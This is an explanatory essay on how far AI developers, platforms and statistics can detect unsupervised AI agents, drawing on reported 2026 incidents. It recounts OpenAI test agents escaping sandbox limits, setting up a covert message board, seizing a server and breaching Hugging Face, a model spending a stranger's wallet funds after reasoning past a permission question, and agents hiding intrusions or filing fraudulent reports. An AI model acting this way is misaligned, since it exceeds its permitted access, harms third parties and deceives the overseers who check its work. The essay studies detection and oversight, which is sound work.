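An agent with its own email account may leave nothing on a public page, but if it uses a commercial model, the model's provider receives everything the harness sends. The provider can store the operator's instructions, the record of earlier steps and each action the model requests. It also knows which account pays and when each request arrived. Many current models write out their reasoning before they choose an action, and the provider can store that text too.

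A model's written reasoning can explain an action that looks ordinary from outside. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes a test on 26 June 2026 in which an OpenAI model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not supplied and used it to buy something it needed for its task. The seller would have seen only a normal payment. The model's reasoning raised the question of permission, then argued that the wallet's details were public, that its owner had probably abandoned the money, and that somebody might steal it anyway. OpenAI had this reasoning from the start but did not identify the incident until September.

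How much a developer sees also depends on who runs the harness. In its own tests, the developer runs the harness and can record every step. When a customer runs it, the developer can see, for example, that the model output a command to send an email, but not whether the harness sent the email or a person deleted it first.

### How long does Claude work alone?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's records to estimate how closely people supervise its Claude models. The records come from two sources. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the company can follow a session from beginning to end. The other is its public API, through which thousands of customers connect their own software to Claude. The API covers more kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same agent. It therefore individually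 analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single request by the model to use a tool.

For Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of a turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two likely reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which made sessions more varied, and people may have returned to more limited tasks after the holidays.

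Turn length is a rough measure of supervision. A user may watch the screen for the whole 45 minutes, and a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn with no more supervision than before. The measure also covers only interactive sessions, which a person starts and can interrupt, so it leaves out agents that run on a timer, like those on Moltbook. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 is also limited to interactive sessions.

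Anthropic also found that people's habits change with experience. Claude Code normally asks its user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. New users gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they monitor the agent and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

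The API results are more relevant to unsupervised agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the sampled tool calls, while the other 27%, about 270,000 calls, showed no sign of human involvement. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

These percentages could be wrong in either direction. Claude itself classified the calls, and when Anthropic's staff checked some by hand, they found that it sometimes reported a person where there was none but was nearly always right when it reported nobody. The true share of calls without a person could therefore be higher than 27%. It could also be lower, because a customer's employee may review the agent's work before it takes effect, and Anthropic can't see that.

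Even so, this is good evidence that language models routinely act without a person approving each action. Most of this activity seems harmless. The groups of calls that Claude rated most autonomous included checks that computer systems were working, meeting reminders, and cryptocurrency trades, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to involve irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, and many of those may never have touched a public website, so the 27% can't be used as an estimate for the open internet.

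The study was also poorly suited to finding rogue or criminal agents. To protect privacy, Anthropic left out groups of calls that came from too few customers, so a technique used by only one operator would not appear. Anthropic also believes that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests, but it could not reliably tell tests from real attacks by looking at the requests. Investigating an individual account could reveal more, but only if something first led Anthropic to look at it.

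### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own tests, where the company had far better access to records than it has for a customer's agent. The case shows that a developer can miss unauthorised activity even with that access.

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the tests ran in sandboxes that were meant to have no direct internet access. The agents could get software from an internal server, and on 12 May one of them used that server to leave a message asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such messages and began replying. By 26 May, agents had also found a way through the server to the internet.

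Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. The staff who responded traced the scan to a cybersecurity test and found that its agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

The agents' activity overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used. But the managers responsible for incidents did not understand why the message board mattered, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

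Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act matters more for judging detection. By 5 July, staff had seen the communication, the forbidden internet access and the takeover of the server. They had enough evidence to stop the tests, but they treated each discovery as less serious than it was.

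OpenAI's own report is the main evidence for these early warnings. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident independently, but Fortune (2026) reports that it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The 27 June alert and the server's failure fall outside that period.

### Would better monitoring have stopped it?

Before the breach, OpenAI had software that searched models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but ran it mainly on agents that its employees used for programming, not on research tests. The plans of agents in those tests were often on record, but no monitor was reading them when they could have been useful.

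OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Someone is on duty at all hours to receive the most serious alerts. If responders can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

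That claim is plausible, because the models described their attempts at deception openly in their reasoning. OpenAI also found no case in which an agent managed to alter the logs that its monitors read. But the company improved its searches after studying this incident, so success on the same records is a weak test of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar incident. Staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the new software.

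Following the rule could take a lot of staff time. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. If staff needed half an hour to rule out each of the 1,000 false alerts, the work would take 500 hours a day, or about 21 people on duty at all times. A company can avoid this by sending staff only the most serious alerts, but then it will miss agents whose first steps look minor, as a note about a missing file did in May.

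Software that checks agents' work can also miss how they did it. Financiarul reports that in one June test, a model downloaded hospital data from a government website after the site had blocked it. A second model marked some of the answers right and some wrong but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. On 6 October, the checking model itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about a test's results.

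### How the two companies identified the attacker

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The Record reports that Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 attack events, and that its staff tried to analyse them with leading AI models but complained that the models' safety filters hindered the analysis. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

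The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It still did not know that its own agents had carried out the attack. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI that other agents were attacking its internal systems. This was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

While investigating that alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files that agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details. Hugging Face had already done so in response to the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard about the earlier cancellation. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage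 account.

Hugging Face could see what the attackers had done to its systems, and OpenAI could see what its agents had stored, but the connection became clear only when the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI might have taken longer to ask if the agents had not interfered with its own systems on 19 July. If it had searched its logs for Hugging Face's name as soon as the attack became public, it would probably have identified the agents by 17 July.

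A few days matter because an attack can move quickly. In this one, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI made the link nine days after those first commands and announced it a day later, which was fast compared with other incidents in 2026.

### Cases that took months to find

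The table shows when agents acted and when their developer knew. All four cases involve OpenAI's agents, partly because OpenAI has published more detailed dates than are available for other developers' incidents. The table therefore can't show whether OpenAI detects agents more slowly than its competitors do.

| Case | Activity began | First noticed by | OpenAI knew | OpenAI told others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
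| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| DseWiki edits | May | A wiki moderator, 2 June | Probably by 21 June | Confirmed publicly in early September |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Apparently OpenAI | August | Australian government on 10 September |
| Payment from a stranger's wallet | 26 June | Apparently OpenAI | September | The public in mid-October |

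OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn that an agent had accessed the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it twelve weeks after the access. Until then, it could have investigated only if its own staff had noticed the access.

The wallet payment was one of four June incidents that OpenAI disclosed together. According to Financiarul, OpenAI found three of them only in August or September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI rated two of the four "critical". One was the hospital data download. In the other, an agent meant to look for public information got into an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. It did not mention this to the evaluators, so anyone checking only its final answer would have missed the intrusion.

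In other cases, OpenAI found the behaviour fairly early but published it late. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the discovery dates for incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. OpenAI discovered on 25 May that a model had used somebody else's exposed access key without permission while answering a question about a California county's finances, and the public learned about it 114 days later. Readers who know only when an incident was published can't tell whether the delay came from slow detection or slow disclosure.

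These delays cover only the incidents that OpenAI has found. Any incident it has not yet found has already gone undetected for longer than the known ones from the same month, so the average delay will rise if OpenAI finds more.

### What developers found when they looked back

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began searching its older records. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of material. OpenAI expected the review to take months and still considered the Hugging Face breach the most severe case it had found.

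The total of more than 100 notices is not a count of break-ins, because a notice can concern an agent that used a website in a way the site's owner had not intended, and one incident can affect several organisations. By mid-October, OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. Its agents may have misbehaved most in those months, or the company may have searched those records first.

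Nobody can read 50 petabytes, so software has to select what people look at. OpenAI used this approach to search millions of training and test runs for behaviour like what it had seen in the Hugging Face case. Like the volunteers' search for names from DseWiki, this kind of search is probably better at finding more of what is already known than at finding something new.

Anthropic's review was smaller but also relied on old records. It covered 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins at real organisations. Claude broke into four companies, according to another published count. The fourth break-in may have happened after the review or outside the runs it covered, or the review may have missed it. Google's Gemini also broke into three companies during security experiments, so unauthorised activity in tests is not limited to one developer's models.

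These reviews are the best evidence that developers can find and report their own agents' misconduct. OpenAI published cases that embarrassed it. The wallet payment might never have become known otherwise, because the wallet's owner would have had little reason to suspect an AI agent. A company that wanted only to protect its reputation could have left out the question of permission in the model's reasoning.

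The delays show that a developer's silence proves little. In July, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it knew of no unauthorised payment by its agents, even though the payment had already happened. A developer that reports no incidents offers little reassurance if it hasn't searched its records, and even a completed search finds only the incidents it can recognise.

A developer may also choose not to disclose what it knows. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the activity on DseWiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that it had not considered the edits a security incident and that they resembled behaviour it had already reported. It handled the Hugging Face breach through its normal security process because, SiliconANGLE reports, the breach had affected the security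 of both companies. Agents had got past their restrictions in both cases, but the public heard about the Hugging Face breach within a day and about the DseWiki edits only after outsiders had found them.

OpenAI's new disclosure rules may shorten some delays. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI intends to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations. This exception is reasonable because a victim may need time to close a security hole, but it covers many of the cases in which an agent reached somebody else's systems. The deadlines also can't apply until OpenAI has noticed the agent.

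Companies know about other incidents, but the public has no useful details about them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's technical documents and two that companies shared anonymously. METR notes that the public material often contains very little information. Outsiders can count these incidents but can't check whether the company noticed them immediately or months later.

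### Agents outside a developer's logs

All of these cases involved models that ran on their developers' computers or in tests that the developers controlled. When an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the developer sees none of the instructions, output or account details. The developer may know how many times people have downloaded the model, but one download can end up running on a thousand machines or on none.

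Some of these machines are visible to strangers because their owners have left them open to the internet. The count of 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama servers gives an idea of how common self-hosted models are, but it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of private agents. Many of the servers may be idle or answer only occasional questions, and the count excludes machines that careful operators keep behind firewalls.

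Attackers can also use an open server without its owner's knowledge, as the operators of the tool that Symantec caught had planned to do. The model's developer has no record of their instructions. The server may keep one, but an owner who set up the model as a weekend project and forgot about it probably won't check.

If an attacker uses stolen access to a commercial model, the provider receives the attacker's instructions but may attribute them to the account's owner. Similarly, when a request comes through a reseller, the provider sees the reseller's account and may not know which customer sent the request.

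An operator can also divide an agent's work between companies, as the person behind the matplotlib agent did. One model might read a victim's old posts and another write the attack on that person. Neither request would look especially suspicious on its own. Anthropic's study covers only Claude, so it has the same limitation. If an agent moves to a competitor's model, Anthropic's records show only that its requests have stopped.

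### What a cloud host could see

A company that rents out computers can sometimes see an agent that no model provider can. It usually knows who pays for a machine, how long the machine has run and which addresses it connects to. It could look for a machine that exchanges data with a model service every few seconds, day and night, and visits many unrelated websites in between. That pattern would fit both an agent and an ordinary business product that sends customers' questions to a chatbot and looks up the answers.

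If the model runs on the rented machine itself, the host sees no traffic to a model service. Heavy use of graphics processors might suggest a language model, but people also rent them to edit video or train weather models, and a small language model can run without them. To be certain, the host would have to inspect the customer's files or memory, which customers expect it not to do. Encryption may also prevent the host from reading what the machine sends.

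Agents can also hide behind another customer of a cloud service. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud service, and sent traffic through it. OpenAI reports that the agents stayed within that customer's part of the service, and Modal said that its own platform had not been compromised. To Modal, the traffic would have appeared to come from a paying customer's legitimate program. Tracing it to the account would have led Modal to that customer, who was also a victim of the attack.

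A host is more useful once somebody else has found an agent. Microsoft could normally have matched the network addresses behind the DseWiki edits to a customer in its own records, and Tencent could have done the same for the agents that visited Amap. But the outside researchers had no right to demand that information, and a host would lose customers if it named them whenever a stranger suspected an AI agent. Police or a court can usually compel a host to identify a customer, but they need a suspected offence, and an unsupervised agent that only posts comments may not be breaking any law.

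## What follows when a search finds nothing?

If a website, platform or model provider searches all its records and finds no agent, the strength of that evidence depends on the claim it is used to support.

The DseWiki case refuted the claim that there are no unsupervised agents anywhere on the internet, since one confirmed case is enough. Even without that case, no search could have proved the claim, because every search is limited and an agent could be active outside its limits. The claim that there are no operatorless agents anywhere could likewise be refuted by one case but not proved by a search, and nobody has publicly confirmed such a case.

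A claim must specify a kind of agent, a place, a period and a number before a search can test it. For example, a large random sample and a detector with known error rates could support or contradict the claim that language models ran fewer than 1,000 of a platform's accounts in October. The result would not apply to email, private chats or the same platform in November.

### How far an empty search should move an opinion

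Suppose someone thinks a forum has a 50% chance of containing agents, and their search finds none. Out of 100 such forums, 50 would have agents. If the search has a 10% chance of detecting agents where they exist, it finds them on 5 forums and finds nothing on the other 95. Agents are present on 45 of those 95, so the probability falls only from 50% to 47%. If the search has a 90% chance of detecting them, it finds nothing on 55 forums. Agents are present on 5 of those, so the probability falls to 9%.

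Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, extends this to any starting probability. If p is the probability before the search and d is the chance of detection, the probability after an empty search is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). Someone who started at 90% would still be at 47% after the better search. Two people who started with different probabilities can therefore reasonably disagree after the same empty search, although both should be less confident than before that agents are there. The calculation assumes that the search never flags a forum that has no agents.

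The chance of detection is usually lower than it seems because several things have to go right. If a search covers 40% of the places where an agent might act, half of the agents there leave a trace, and the searchers recognise half of the traces, the chance of finding a particular agent is 10%. Even if the searchers recognised every trace, the chance would be only 20%.

Repeating a search helps if each attempt has an independent chance of finding an agent. If the initial probability that agents are present is 50%, ten independent searches that each have a 10% chance of detecting them would lower it to 26% if all ten found nothing. Ten searches for the same telltale phrase would leave it near 47%, because all ten would miss an agent that never posts the phrase.

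An empty search can be strong evidence against a large population of agents but almost no evidence against a small one. If a search has a 1% chance of finding any given agent, independently of the others, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one of 500 but will almost certainly miss a lone agent.

### Ten thousand accounts and no flags

Researchers who can sample a platform's accounts at random can use an empty result to calculate an upper limit on the share that are agents. If that share is p and the detector catches every agent it checks, the chance that one random account is not an agent is 1 − p, and the chance that n random accounts include no agents is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, since any larger share would make an empty result even less likely.

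Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a detector that catches every agent checks 10,000 random accounts and flags none, the 95% upper limit on the share of accounts run by agents is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the detector catches only 30% of agents, the limit must be divided by 0.3, which raises it to 0.1%. On a platform with 100 million accounts, there could then be as many as 100,000 agents.

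The rule depends on random sampling, so accounts a researcher found by following a hashtag don't qualify, however many there are. The 30% must also hold for the agents actually on the platform, which may differ from the ones in the laboratory.

A further assumption is that the detector misses agents independently of one another. A sensitivity of 30% could mean that each account has a 30% chance of being caught, or that the detector catches every account in three fleets out of ten and none in the other seven. If all the agents on a platform belong to one fleet, the second kind of detector has a 70% chance of missing them all, even in a sample of ten million accounts.

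Palisade's honeypot logged over four million further attempts between December 2025 and early 2026 without a new candidate. Under the rule of three, dividing three by four million gives an upper limit of less than one in a million. This doesn't show that agents were extremely rare among attackers, because the attempts weren't a random sample and a single script can account for thousands of them. Even with a random sample, the limit would be a hundred times higher if only one agent in a hundred followed the trap's bait.

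### Eight candidates in eight million

A search that finds a few candidates can be as hard to interpret as one that finds nothing. By January 2025 the same honeypot had recorded 8 potential agents in 8.13 million attempts. If it wrongly flagged one attempt in a million, it would have recorded about 8 even if no agent had ever visited, and chance could easily have made that 3 or 14. The total by itself therefore doesn't show that any agent visited.

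Nobody has shown that the trap's error rate was below one in a million. Showing this would take, by the rule of three, three million attempts known to come from people or scripts, with none of them flagged. The individual sessions are better evidence, because eight candidates are few enough to examine one by one. A platform with 80,000 flags can't do that and has to rely on its error rates.

### Correcting a count for the detector's errors

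Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They use the Rogan-Gladen correction, which requires the test's sensitivity and specificity. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, so a detector that wrongly flags 2% of people has a specificity of 98%.

The flags on a platform come from two groups. If p is the true share of agents, the share of accounts flagged is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Solving for p gives:

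p = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 65% flags 3% of a random sample. If its specificity is 98%, the estimated prevalence is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.65 − 0.02), or about 1.6%. If its specificity is 97%, the estimate is zero, because false positives alone would account for the 3%.

| Specificity | Accounts wrongly flagged per 1,000 people | Estimated share of agents |
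|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 3.1% |
| 98% | 20 | 1.6% |
| 97.5% | 25 | 0.8% |
| 97% | 30 | 0% |
| 96% | 40 | −1.6% |

A negative share is impossible, so the last row would mean that the assumed specificity was wrong or that the sample was unusual. On a platform with a million accounts, a specificity of 98% would imply about 16,000 agents, while 97% would imply none. Researchers would need to test the detector on roughly 3,700 accounts known to belong to people to measure a specificity of about 97.5% to within half a percentage point. The website experiments had a few dozen people at most.

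Sensitivity matters less in this example because an error in it changes only the size of the estimate, while a small error in specificity can determine whether there seem to be any agents at all. At a specificity of 98%, halving the sensitivity to 32.5% would about double the estimate, to 3.3%.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. Investigators could apply this method, called capture-recapture, to websites where agents have posted.

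Suppose one team finds 40 such sites, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 sites, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the sites that exist, the total is 100, since 30 is 30% of 100. Together the teams found 58 different sites, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

This works only if the teams search independently and every site is equally easy to find. In the next invented example, each team has a 60% chance of finding a conspicuous site and a 4% chance of finding an obscure one.

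| Type of site | Number that exist | Found by team A | Found by team B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Obscure | 150 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 36 | 36 | 18 |

The estimate is 36 × 36 / 18, or 72 sites, although there are 200. Half of the sites each team found are also on the other team's list, which makes the search look nearly complete, but the overlap comes entirely from the conspicuous sites. Sites that neither team could have found, such as private chat rooms, don't affect the estimate.

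The formula will also give far too high a total if one team looks only at wikis and the other only at text-sharing pages, because their lists will hardly overlap.

The published lists of sites that OpenAI's agents used are unsuitable for this calculation because the investigators did not search independently or apply the same standard of proof.

### Why the internet breaks these methods

All these calculations are routine in medicine and ecology. On the internet as a whole, their assumptions fail.

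Random sampling requires a sampling frame, a list of everything the sample could include, and nobody has a list of the places where an agent might act. A computer can scan all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in the internet's older numbering system (IPv4), but one address may serve thousands of people, and an agent can change address between two requests. The scan would also miss email and pages behind a login. Smaller frames do exist, such as all the accounts on a platform or all the edits to a wiki. A researcher with access to one of these can set a limit on agent activity there, but has no basis for extending that limit to the rest of the internet.

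A search's sensitivity is also hard to establish. Researchers can estimate it with planted accounts, as in the 62% figure for Reddit's filters, but applying that estimate to unknown agents requires assuming that they resemble the planted ones.

A detector's sensitivity also falls with use, even if no operator learns anything. Suppose a platform has 80 careless agents, of which its detector catches 90%, and 20 careful ones, of which it catches 10%. The first sweep removes 74 of the 100. Most of the remaining 26 are careful, so a second sweep with the same detector would catch only about 9 of them, or 35%. Anyone who still assumed a sensitivity of 74% would estimate that there were about 12 agents before the second sweep, when there were 26.

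Operators learn, and the population of agents changes quickly. The agents on DseWiki had stopped posting by early July, so someone who sampled the site carefully in August would have found none at work.

### The outages of November 2026

People can also make the opposite mistake of seeing agents where there are none. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, US air traffic, the payroll software company Workday, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and an internal network of the US National Security Agency. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports that warnings of a global cyberattack on 17 November were spreading on social media at almost the same time. When real failures followed, users connected them to the rumour.

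On 16 November Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, told Fox News that somebody in the technology industry had blamed recent outages on "the SI". Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) explains that SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the remark was not the report of a rogue machine that it sounded like. The contact's theory was that self-repairing code written by AI had overwhelmed older systems. Mullin also said that the outages were unrelated and that he was 98% certain they were not a cyberattack.

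The technical explanations were ordinary. Microsoft blamed a software bug dating from July, rerouted Teams traffic and a temporary shortage of server capacity. According to UA.News, more than 80% of the servers in the affected gateway became unavailable at one point, and Microsoft found no sign of a cyberattack or interference by AI. JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug. Two accounts of the air traffic failure describe a problem with network equipment but differ in detail. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) links the failure to the installation of a router. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, links it to a single faulty router in Arkansas.

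These findings are much stronger evidence than a search of the public internet that finds nothing, because the companies had access to their own systems and found specific faults that could account for what happened. An agent could in principle have caused one of the faults, but nothing reported so far requires that explanation.

AI may still have contributed indirectly to the outages. In October Microsoft released a record 1,400 security patches, compared with 170 a year earlier, according to 24 Kanal's *Кибератаки, ИИ или случайность* (2026). AI tools now find flaws faster than people do, and companies that rush to patch old systems are more likely to break something. That could make outages more frequent even if no agent acted on its own. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the same outlet that these were ordinary failures that happened to coincide.

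Random events often cluster, so outages that occur close together may be a coincidence. *Tech outages*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, finds the timing too striking for that and compares the spread of the failures to determined minds working in sync. But if there were 150 newsworthy outages a year, spread at random, an average week would have about three, and there would be roughly a 77% chance of at least one week with seven or more. The figure of 150 is invented, and a much lower one would make the cluster more surprising. Reporting can also make a cluster look larger, because once people have noticed one outage, journalists report others that they might have ignored in a quieter week.

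The column also treats the media's muted response as suspicious. But heavy coverage would have looked like confirmation too, so no amount of coverage could have counted against the claim. If silence is just as likely with a hidden swarm as without one, then by Bayes' theorem it doesn't change the probability that the swarm exists.

People had jumped to the same conclusion a year earlier, when Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025. Hindustan Times' *Was AI behind AWS outage?* reports that one user on X was sure AI was behind it, while admitting to having no proof. Amazon traced the problem to an error in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

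### Do operatorless agents already exist?

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, wrote that he "wouldn't be terribly surprised if the number" of rogue AIs "was greater than zero already". *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*, a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes the remark within a long passage and describes him as still holding that job. *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme*, Forbes BiH's translation of a US Forbes article by Conor Murray, traces the remark to a post on X and reports that Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026.

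Achiam's remark is a well-informed person's guess, and he reports no sighting. He adds that any existing rogue AIs are probably not very capable, and he doesn't expect them to last long without substantial human help. An agent that depends on such help is not operatorless in the sense used here. He expects many rogue AIs to exist in a few years.

If agents without operators survive only briefly, a search can easily miss them. Suppose one appears somewhere every week and survives for two days. On average, only about 0.3 of them would exist at any moment, so a perfect search of the entire internet would find none about three times out of four, even though 52 would appear over a year. Finding none today therefore doesn't show that none existed this year, and old records are a better way to test that.

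One argument that such agents already exist is that most of what they would need is already here, from self-copying in the laboratory to the use of other people's servers, passwords and money. Forbes BiH reports that Achiam believes models would not have to be much better than today's to support themselves. The number of agents also makes accidents more likely. If people have left five million agents running and one in a million ends up sustaining itself, there are five self-sustaining agents. Nobody knows either number, so this example shows only that a very rare accident could be enough to produce some.

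The parts exist, but that does not mean an agent has combined them on the open internet. It would have to keep finding computing power as machine owners fixed security holes, noticed unexpected bills and shut machines down. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), finds early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. This is evidence against an AI that nobody could stop, but weaker evidence against a less capable one that nobody has noticed.

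The incidents of 2026 are also weaker evidence for agents without operators than the word "rogue" suggests. Krueger says that rogue AI is "already here", which is true if "rogue" covers any agent that exceeds its instructions, including one with a known owner. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. On this view, the incidents happened because companies failed to control agents they were running themselves. The edits on DseWiki fit this view well, since they stopped when OpenAI apparently switched the agents off.

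The confirmed cases are a biased sample. Investigators can close a case when an operator comes forward, but an agent without an operator has nobody to do that. Sightings of such an agent would stay unexplained, like those of agents run by criminals who kept quiet. It is therefore unsurprising that every solved case had an operator, whether or not agents without operators exist.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose authors disclaim any expertise in AI, objects that there is little evidence of agents acting "of their own volition". Even if that is right, agents could still be operating unsupervised, because software doesn't need a will of its own to do so. A computer worm can go on spreading for years after its author has lost interest.

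Some of the people most worried about AI expect the serious problem to come later. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, warns that an out-of-control swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. But according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. IBTimes UK reports that security experts doubt this, because the internet is fragmented and such a network would need a lot of resources. Neither forecast bears directly on whether a few weak agents are running without an operator now.

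Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, expects many agents to end up with nobody who controls them or answers for them. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he says that to shut down a rogue agent, somebody has to trace a harmful act to it, find the hardware and whoever is responsible for that hardware, and have the power to force a shutdown. He adds that the harm may come from swarms of fairly low-risk agents and become apparent only over time. Nobody would have a reason to start tracing an agent that did no noticeable harm.

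Proving that an agent has no operator is harder still, because an agent whose operator stays silent looks the same from outside. Suppose the searches so far had a 20% chance of coming across an operatorless agent if one existed, a 50% chance of recognising it as a language model, and a 10% chance of then establishing that nobody was running it. They would have had a 1% chance of producing a confirmed case. Someone who was 50% confident that such an agent existed should be 49.7% confident after the searches confirmed none.

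## Would identity checks for agents or people settle the question?

Websites can use identity checks instead of looking for unannounced agents with fingerprints, traps and searches of old records. Legitimate agents prove which service they belong to, or people prove that they are human, and the website can then concentrate on visitors who have proved neither.

### How an agent signs a web request

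The leading scheme for agents is Web Bot Auth, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls a "passport for agents". Bots that identify themselves have mostly done so by name, which anyone can copy, or by publishing their IP addresses, which change when the operator moves to other machines. Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature to each request. The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), sets out the procedure.

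1. The operator generates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The public key can only check them, and the operator publishes it in a directory at a standard place on its own website.
2. The harness signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the forum's name and the location of the operator's directory. The request also states when the signature was made, when it expires and which key made it.
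3. The forum reads the directory's location from the request and downloads the public key. It can keep a copy for later requests.
4. The forum checks the signature with the public key. If somebody has changed a signed part of the request, or used a different key, the check fails.

If the forum can't get the key, perhaps because the operator's website is down, it should treat the request as unverified rather than invalid.

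If a signature covers only the forum's name, anyone who obtains the request can reuse the signature for other requests to the same forum until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. They provide no way to revoke a stolen key, so the operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for each website to discard its old copy.

### What a signature proves

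A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from that directory signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. A criminal could buy a domain name, publish a key there, sign every request correctly, and move to a new domain when websites block the old one. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

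A signature also doesn't show that a language model is involved, since a fixed script can sign requests just as easily. It doesn't show whether anyone is supervising either, because the protocol doesn't cover how a user directs an agent. A comment that a person approved would carry the same kind of signature as one that nobody read.

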